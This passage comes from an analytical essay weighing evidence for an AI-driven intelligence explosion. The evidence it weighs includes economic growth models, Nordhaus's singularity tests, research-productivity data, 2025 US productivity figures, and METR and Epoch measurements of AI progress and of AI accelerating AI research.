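Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, the two inputs replace each other well, so computing power sets no fixed limit on progress. The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI systems, and it finds that limited computing power holds progress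 back.

The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn by extrapolating from small experiments. If they can learn enough, clever planning can save a great deal of computing. If methods that work at small scale often fail at large scale, researchers have to run the large experiments. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small systems already works in some cases, and that AI researchers may discover better ways to extrapolate. More efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the computing needed for both the experiments and the largest systems, leaving the ratio between them unchanged.

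### From AI research to economic output

Software could improve explosively without causing explosive growth in world output. Economists who discuss such growth usually have a specific rate in mind. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined explosive growth as an increase in gross world product of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. This doesn't require a singularity, since growth at a steady 30 per cent a year is exponential.

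Davidson argued that growth on this scale is plausible in this century if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work. His main reason is that AI could restore Kremer's loop, with higher output paying for more AI workers instead of larger families.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and found three in favour. The first is this restored loop. The second is that an AI workforce could expand much faster than a human one. If a machine costs $50,000 and earns $50,000 a year after running costs, an owner who spends all the earnings on more machines doubles their number in about a year. Human populations take decades to double. The third is that automating many jobs within a short period would raise output quickly, even if growth slowed again afterwards.

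The restored loop is mathematically stronger than the software loop. Suppose that machines do all the work, including research. Let K be the number of machines, s the share of output that people invest, and η the share of income that goes to land and other resources whose supply is fixed. Then

growth rate of K = sA/K^η

growth rate of A = cK^λ/A^β

The first growth rate rises as long as technology grows more than η times as fast as the number of machines. The second rises as long as technology grows less than r times as fast as the number of machines. Both conditions can hold at once whenever r is greater than η. If fixed resources receive a tenth of all income, an r of 0.3 is enough for a singularity in the equations. In the software loop, progress would fade with an r of 0.3, because the number of computers is fixed, whereas this economy can build more.

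Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore a weaker objection to explosive output growth than to a software explosion. But the result holds only if machines do every kind of work and the share η stays small, which are both strong assumptions. If land, energy or raw materials have no good substitutes, people will spend a growing part of their income on them as everything else gets cheaper, so η will rise towards 1 and the loop will stop.

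Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation, shortages in production and businesses' slow adoption of new technology. They thought most would probably not be decisive on their own. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour across the economy, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how soon physical limits would matter and how much abilities beyond the human level would be worth.

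A bottleneck of the kind Aghion, Jones and Jones describe could rule out a singularity and still allow a period of the explosive growth Davidson describes. Suppose that work no machine can do limits total output to ten times its present level. If the economy reaches that limit in eight years, it grows by an average of 33 per cent a year, which is above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. If it takes twenty years, growth averages 12 per cent, which would be extraordinary but below the threshold.

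The speed of that transition depends partly on processes that better software cannot speed up. Chan and colleagues call for urgent preparation, but accept that even AI systems superior to people at everything might not accelerate technology very much. Scientific experiments, building supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. These delays lengthen the generation time of the whole economy, which has to build and install each round of machines before the next round can benefit from them.

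## Tests on productivity and research data

If a singularity arrived gradually, national statistics would first show faster growth and a larger share of income going to capital. The economist William Nordhaus, whose history of computing speeds served earlier as a check on Kurzweil, looked for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He contrasted the idea of a singularity with a much older tradition in economics, going back to Malthus, of predicting that growth will slow or stop. He first circulated the paper in 2015, and all his data predate ChatGPT.

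### Two routes to faster growth

Nordhaus divides the economy into information, such as computers and software, and everything else. Only information gets cheaper quickly. It can speed up the whole economy through what people buy or how firms produce.

On the demand side, total growth is roughly the average of growth in the two parts, weighted by spending. Suppose productivity rises by 10 per cent a year in information and by 1 per cent elsewhere. If people spend a tenth of their money on information, the average is 1.9 per cent. If falling prices lead them to spend half their money on it, the average rises to 5.5 per cent, but if falling prices reduce that share to a twentieth, the average drops to 1.45 per cent. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. The cheaper good's share of spending grows if the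 elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, as in Baumol's account of farming.

The supply-side route also depends on an elasticity of substitution, this time between workers and information capital. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a typical simulation by Nordhaus in which the number of workers is fixed, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant, so this singularity does not require a superhuman mind or a machine that designs its successor.

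The shift in income towards capital is also slow. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, capital's income doubles relative to labour's only when the effective amount of capital has grown 32-fold, which takes about 36 years at 10 per cent a year. With an elasticity of 2, a fourfold increase would be enough. If people invest a constant share of output, the growth rate itself eventually rises by about 10 per cent a year, so output follows a double exponential rather than a hyperbola.

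### Seven tests, two passes

Nordhaus derives six predictions from the supply side and one from the demand side.

| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards cheaper information | Buyers don't switch readily enough | Fail |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fail |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rising by about half a point a year | Pass, about 100 years away |
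| Capital goods get much cheaper | Slow decline, except for computers | Fail |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly falling | Fail |
| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising | Pass, over 100 years away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fail |

A simple calculation reproduces the timescale for capital's share of income. In the simulation of Nordhaus's model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows by about 2 per cent a year, so capital's share follows a logistic curve. If the share starts at 40 per cent, roughly the American figure, it gains about half a percentage point a year at first and reaches 90 per cent after about 125 years. If it gained half a point every year, it would reach 90 per cent after 100 years and 100 per cent after 120. Both calculations put the 90 per cent mark in the twenty-second century.

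A rising capital share is weak evidence even for a date that distant, since unions losing bargaining power or dominant firms raising their prices can also cause it. An economy could also fail the wage test and still be close to an explosion. In Nordhaus's model, wages grow 80 per cent as fast as output, because workers remain useful and each has more and more machinery to work with. If AI could replace workers completely, no one would pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does the same job, and wages might fall while output soared. Slow wage growth is therefore stronger evidence against his model than against a singularity.

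The productivity test is harder to dismiss. Growth must speed up at some stage if it is to become much faster gradually, but Nordhaus found that it had slowed. His data cover a short period compared with the population and output curves, but periods of fast or slow growth tend to last, so decades of slow growth make a gradual take-off in the next few years less likely.

### What steady growth costs

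Productivity figures don't show how much work went into each improvement. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured that work in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Jones's 1995 equation underlies the models of AI research.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Companies report research spending more often than staff numbers, so the paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending by the average income of male college graduates. A firm that spends $100 million when graduates earn $100,000 counts as having 1,000 researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. If a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a fixed percentage, research productivity would stay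 constant.

Research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require 18 times as much research effort. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, the number would have been doubling about every 40 days by 2014. Estimates of the decline for the whole industry range from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26, depending on how much of each company's research is counted, and the estimate for Intel alone is about 350, so the decline is much more certain than its exact size.

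For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has fallen by a factor of a little under two. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years. To keep growing at the same rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years.

The same decline appears in more than 85 per cent of the listed companies in their sample. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. However, cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s, and one of two measures for cotton research rose slightly. Clancy considers these results alongside other studies in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and reaches the conclusion in his title.

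Other causes could explain part of the decline. Bloom and his co-authors mention that established firms may do more research to protect their market position, and that the United States has cut public funding for research as a share of output. A country could reverse either of these changes, but it could not make the same easy discoveries again.

The definition of research productivity is open to dispute. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. By its count, chips had gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s and were 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first had, with about 25 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive. Bloom and colleagues concede the point and write that their title might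 be more accurate as a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for the singularity hypothesis, since the forecasts assume growth that is at least exponential.

### Why a straight line can mislead

The record of Moore's law is a straight line on a logarithmic plot because research effort happened to grow fast enough to offset falling productivity per researcher. Extending the line assumes that research effort will keep growing.

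The equation that Bloom and colleagues fit to chips implies that if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have become about 1,000 times as dense by 2014, instead of about 3 million times. Each doubling would by then have taken eight years. A forecast that extended the early trend would have been far too high, and the early data would have given no sign of the slowdown.

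The supply of people limits this process. If one worker in a hundred does research today and the workforce stops growing, six more doublings of the number of researchers would put 64 workers in a hundred into research. At one doubling every 13 years, that would happen by the end of the century or soon after, and a seventh doubling would be impossible. The need for more researchers also weakens Kurzweil's claim that technology speeds up its own progress. Better tools presumably helped the chip designers of 2014, but not enough to make up for the harder problems, so the industry hired more people.

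### Could AI supply the researchers?

Supporters of an intelligence explosion accept most of this but argue that AI would end the shortage of people. Chan and colleagues, for example, estimate that one company's computers might do the work of 20 million researchers.

A single large increase in the research workforce would raise growth only temporarily. Suppose AI tripled the research workforce of an economy whose technology grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and the workforce then stopped growing. If ideas kept getting harder to find at the past economy-wide rate, growth would jump to 4.5 per cent, then fall back to 1.5 per cent after about 13 years.

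If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress can keep accelerating only if the returns ratio r is above 1. Bloom and colleagues' measurements imply a value of r for each field, under their assumption that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas.

| Field | Research productivity halves every | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 10 years | 5 |
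| Listed companies, by sales, over three decades | 6 years | 0.9 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 13 years | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (first measure) | 7 years | 0.14 |

The study that sceptics cite most often thus contains one of the numbers most favourable to an explosion. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew so fast, not because ideas ran out sooner than in other fields. But a loop that runs through chip factories is slow whatever the value of r, because its generation time is long. The economy-wide figure of 0.3 is far too low for a loop that runs on research alone, and would suffice only in the models of explosive output, where machines do every kind of work.

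### The American figures for 2025

Nordhaus's main finding was that productivity growth was slowing, but by 2025 it no longer was. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, with output up 5.4 per cent and hours up 0.5 per cent. An annual rate is the rise that would result if the quarter's pace lasted all year, so the actual rise in the quarter was about 1.2 per cent. Productivity was 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier.

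In the fourth quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8 per cent, while output growth dropped to 2.6 per cent. Productivity for 2025 as a whole was 2.2 per cent higher than in 2024, according to the bureau's figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. Average annual growth since 1947 is about 2.1 per cent, so 2025 was an ordinary year by that standard.

Average growth over longer periods depends on the starting date. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, puts growth since the beginning of 2023 at 2.7 per cent a year, well above trend. The Productivity Institute starts at the end of 2019, before the pandemic, and gets 2.0 per cent. Both figures can be right if productivity grew by only about 1.4 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to the beginning of 2023, in which case some of the later growth may be recovery from a weak period. American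 productivity also grew strongly between 1996 and 2004, when businesses adopted the Internet, and then slowed again.

Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked the jump to heavy business investment in AI. The timing doesn't fit well, because Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* dates the firmer growth to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and few businesses could have been using it for much.

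AI spending can also raise productivity figures without making production more efficient. Building a data centre, apart from the imported parts, counts as output in the year it is built, whether or not the computers are ever useful. Once it is running, it adds to the equipment each worker has. If capital earns 40 per cent of income and investment raises capital per hour by an extra 2 per cent, labour productivity rises by an extra 0.8 per cent under standard growth accounting, with no improvement in technology. Total factor productivity removes this effect, so it is the better measure for testing the singularity hypothesis. Rapid growth in AI investment shows that investors expect large returns, not that AI has produced them.

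Capital's share of income is probably still rising, which was one of the two singularity tests that Nordhaus found the data passed. Labour costs per unit of output rose by 1.3 per cent during 2025, while consumer prices rose faster. If the prices that businesses charge also rose faster than those costs, labour's share of income fell and capital's rose, though one year of data is weak evidence about the next hundred years.

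### How late the statistics would be

The first official productivity figures normally appear about five weeks after the quarter ends, but those for the third quarter of 2025 came two months late because of a 43-day government shutdown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics continues to revise the figures after publication. In March 2026 it lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter back to the spring of 2024. Its output estimates did not change, so measured productivity rose, and estimated average growth over the current business cycle went from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year.

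Random variation causes a longer delay. Suppose growth in a typical year differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points. If the trend rose by one point, it would take about nine years of data to distinguish the rise from noise by the usual statistical standard. A rise of three points would take one year. An explosion would therefore show up in the statistics soon after it reached the wider economy, but a modest acceleration could go undetected for most of a decade.

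Nordhaus's tests would not detect an abrupt change in advance, because they measure gradual shifts in shares and growth rates, which a sudden breakthrough might not produce until it was well under way. Their results are evidence against smooth acceleration, but hardly any evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, which could begin without earlier acceleration.

They could also miss a change that began inside a few laboratories. A sector that makes up a thousandth of American output and triples in size within a year adds 0.2 per cent to the total, about as much as the March revision added to average yearly growth. This assumes that the sector sells what it makes. A company that used AI to do research ten times faster, and kept the results for building its next system, would at first appear in the national accounts mainly as a buyer of computers and electricity. Until its products reached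 customers, the evidence would be in the laboratories' own measures of their research speed.

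## Measurements of AI progress: steady or speeding up

An explosion should show up in tests of AI systems sooner than in national statistics. Two series of test results dominate the discussion. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete, and Epoch combines scores from many tests into one index. Both show very fast progress. The important question for the singularity hypothesis is whether the rate of progress is constant, which makes growth exponential, or keeps rising.

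### METR's time horizon

METR collects software and research tasks and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs an AI system on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. A system with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour, most of the shorter ones and few of the much longer ones. The horizon refers to the time people need, and the system itself may finish in minutes.

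METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and published new estimates for 14 systems (METR 2026). The table shows the doubling times between four of these systems, calculated from their new estimates and release dates. The last column uses METR's estimates from the old tasks instead.

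| From | To | Horizon, new tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.5 to 60 minutes | 174 days | 211 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 60 to 214 minutes | 89 days | 126 days |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 214 to 320 minutes | 188 days | 102 days |

On the old tasks, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in hyperbolic growth. Progress on the new tasks speeds up and then slows to slightly below its original pace. Both columns cover the same systems and dates. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5, whose estimate rose by 55 per cent with the new tasks, while Opus 4.5's rose by only 11 per cent.

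METR's 95 per cent interval on the new tasks is 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. If GPT-5's true horizon were 160 minutes, well inside its interval, the last two doubling times would be 116 and 109 days, and progress since early 2025 would look steady. The separate intervals slightly overstate the uncertainty in comparing two systems. All the systems attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers every score and part of the error cancels. But the two columns of the table show that a moderate change of tasks can reverse the pattern.

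The start date matters just as much. METR's trend line gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole record since 2019, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. This pattern could come from continuing acceleration or from a single speed-up around the beginning of 2024. A single speed-up would produce it because the longer periods mix slower years with faster ones.

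In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) used the old tasks to estimate a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought a much bigger jump was possible, but concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 per cent faster than before. The first hint of a faster pace in 2024 was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

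### Horizons above 16 hours

In spring 2026 METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 196 days after Opus 4.5, it would have reached 16 hours in about October 2026. At 89 days per doubling, it would have done so in mid-April, so the result fits the faster pace much better. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, puts the old trend at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026 and reports that the researcher's own forecasts looked too cautious within a month. But the interval for Opus 4.5 extends to 12 hours, and if the true value was that high, reaching 16 hours took less than half a doubling.

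Later measurements can't resolve this, because values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, as METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A rough calculation shows why. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose that they all take eight hours, and that success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, from 80 per cent at 25 minutes to 50 per cent at 137 minutes. A system with a 16-hour horizon would then complete about 20 of the 31 tasks, one with a 32-hour horizon about 23, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 26. Chance alone moves such a count by two or three, so the test can barely distinguish a system from another with twice its horizon, as it must to measure doubling times.

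METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates were twice the true times, the horizons that depend on them would be too high by about one doubling.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results on much longer tasks and on some that have no clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the outcome as continued exponential progress on work that a computer can check and weaker results on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a system intensively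 on tasks with checkable answers, so a curve based on such tasks may rise faster than general ability.

Human task time is also an imperfect unit for measuring AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

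Three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall in that easy stretch, so progress before 2025 was slower than the growth in the horizon implies. This strengthens the case that progress sped up, but weakens the case for extending the trend line, because difficulty need not follow a straight line even if human hours do.

### Epoch's index and the change in 2024

Epoch's Capabilities Index rates AI systems by their results on many different tests, rather than by how many hours tasks take humans. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each system together. Because the tests overlap, the index can compare systems that never took the same one, including an old system that fails every modern test and a new one that gets full marks on every old test. The scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test, and equal steps on it represent roughly equal multiples of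 the time horizon. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success.

Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate of 8. Epoch later estimated the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so the pace increased once and has stayed nearly constant since. By the rule of thumb, 8 points a year corresponds to a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points to a doubling every four months. These are close to METR's figures for the early and recent years.

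Growth that speeds up once and then continues at a steady rate is still exponential. In the growth equation, the constant c has risen but the feedback exponent ε is still zero, whereas continuing acceleration requires an ε above zero. For example, a quantity that doubles every four months is growing exponentially, but growth keeps accelerating if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

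| Time since the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 415 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 40 months | 1,024 times | infinite |

No existing test of AI could distinguish steady from accelerating growth after one year, but the difference is large after two. At five points per doubling, the accelerating quantity would gain 17 points in the first year and 27 in the second, while the steady one would gain 15 each year. Epoch's figures since late 2024 look like the steady case and are fairly strong evidence against acceleration this sharp. They provide less evidence about gentler acceleration or about systems that companies have built but not released.

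OpenAI reports a slightly higher rate on its own version of the index. The systems it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures.

A one-time increase could have come from reinforcement learning, which companies began using in 2024 to train language models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this gave a boost that will fade in 2026 or 2027, once the method takes up a sizable share of spending on computing and spending on it can no longer grow faster than the rest.

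OpenAI has published another series that supports this account of 2024 but not the prediction of a slowdown. It records how well each model predicts unfamiliar text after basic training, before developers teach it to reason or follow instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training. From GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, basic training improved a great deal. If the figures are sound, gains from basic training picked up before gains from the later stages had run out. However, Ord suspects that the result is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on little text.

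A smaller series of measurements shows a jump in the time horizon of systems that have to answer at once, without writing out their reasoning. The series' forecast, made with data up to April 2026, was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. But Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so this measurement suffers from the same ceiling as METR's.

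Some apparent acceleration comes from adding together quantities that grow at different rates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster, even if neither company's growth rate increases. As in Hanson's sum of exponentials, the total's growth rate can rise only to that of its fastest-growing part, here tenfold a year.

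### The shrinking doublings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, relies on growth that is faster than exponential. In one of the main possibilities in its underlying forecast, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last, which corresponds to the growth equation with ε at about 0.15. Infinitely many doublings then take ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. If each doubling were 5 per cent shorter than the last, this would take 90 months, and if each were 15 per cent shorter, it would take 30.

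The authors gave three reasons for the bend. First, progress seemed to have quickened in 2024. Second, going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Third, an AI able to do everything people can do would have no finite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the curve must go to infinity at some point.

According to a long critique in June 2025, no data supported the figure of 10 per cent, and the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI systems already were. The second point follows from the formula, because if the next doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinite value comes 45 months from now whether the best systems can handle tasks of one minute or one day. The forecasters replied that some criticisms were right and corrected parts of the model, but kept the possibility of a bend.

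Their argument from an all-capable AI is valid, but it shows only that the horizon would become infinite at some date, not that the bend has begun or how sharp it is. The infinite value might also mean little, as in Ord's example of a machine that stops failing. In December 2025 the forecasters published a new model, which put the full automation of coding a few years later than their first. By April 2026 they estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

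The original curve has had a mixed record. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, another commenter called this strong evidence against the curve, which required 4 hours by the end of the year. To reach 4 hours in time, the horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks. It missed the date, but not by much, since Naam's version of METR's chart has Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026.

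Naam objects that the test no longer resembles real work. He compared the forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how often AI systems complete tasks set by the companies' own staff. After allowing for unclear or impossible requests, he estimates that the systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's horizon are 33 to 41 times higher, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times higher. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times it uses.

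Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI systems real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

Even a large gap would only delay the forecasts if it stayed constant, by about seven doublings for a factor of 100. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because at 80 per cent success OpenAI's figures grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This comparison depends heavily on the choice of 80 per cent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's coding agents, AI systems that work on their own for long stretches, rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve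 of METR's type through these percentages, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Four percentages are too few for precise figures, and both horizons lie outside the range of the data. But they show how the same record can support both verdicts. The agents got much better at long tasks and stayed unreliable at short ones. The first row matters most to someone who can check the results and try again, and the second to someone who needs to leave an agent unattended. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved, which could distort either row.

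### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far for the feedback loop. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased systems. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the company's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause.

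METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also had reservations about the index, which measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement, and about the basis for comparison, since progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR widened the range for the true speed-up to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for such problems.

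Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

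At least part of the change has other explanations. Naam points out that Anthropic started behind its competitors and spent much of the period catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration. This needn't contradict METR, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. The industry-wide figures don't show a doubling either. If AI had doubled the pace everywhere, Epoch's index would be rising by almost 30 points a year, but OpenAI's own figure is 16.4.

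Even a true doubling could be another one-time increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from thezvi, concedes that Anthropic's public systems alone are consistent with a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, but considers this ruled out by the unreleased systems. Anthropic's estimates have also risen, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, before METR's 1.9. But "at least 1.5" is compatible with 1.9, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer systems, so the three numbers are weak evidence of a trend. The post considers the speed-up several months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. That is compatible with Naam's finding that the scenario overestimates task lengths more than a hundredfold, because AI can evidently help researchers a lot while failing at most long tasks.

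The AI companies also publish measures of use and opinion, which are weaker evidence about the loop. By October the typical OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's people. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated their own gain at a factor of 12. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

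OpenAI's figures suggest where people remain the bottleneck. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. AI can help without sustaining acceleration, which requires the returns ratio r to be above 1. METR's report, published about two months later, did not show that r was above 1 either. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

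In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also examined whether Anthropic's systems of mid-July had reached the company's early warning level for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those systems was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning level.

### How soon could anyone tell?

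Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to recognise an explosion in the model where AI does all the research and improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies ability by the same factor, and the observer sees when each one arrives. The observer must decide whether improvements have been arriving at a constant average rate or the rate has risen by a known percentage with each one from the beginning. The test must be wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time, whichever is true.

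If improvements are small, the number needed is approximately

n = 3.19/ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is ε times the natural logarithm of the factor by which one improvement multiplies ability. It measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. The power of two-thirds appears because the rate moves further from its starting value with each improvement, so the evidence grows as the cube of the number of improvements.

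With ε = 0.39 and improvements of 5 per cent, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.05, or 0.019, and n is about 45. Forty-five improvements take 9.7 months on average, compared with 14.3 months at a constant rate. By the end of them, ability has grown ninefold and improvements arrive 2.4 times as fast as they did at first. The explosion comes 16.8 months after the start, on average.

| Each improvement adds | Improvements needed | Average time to detection | Average time left |
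|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 5% | about 45 | 9.7 months | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

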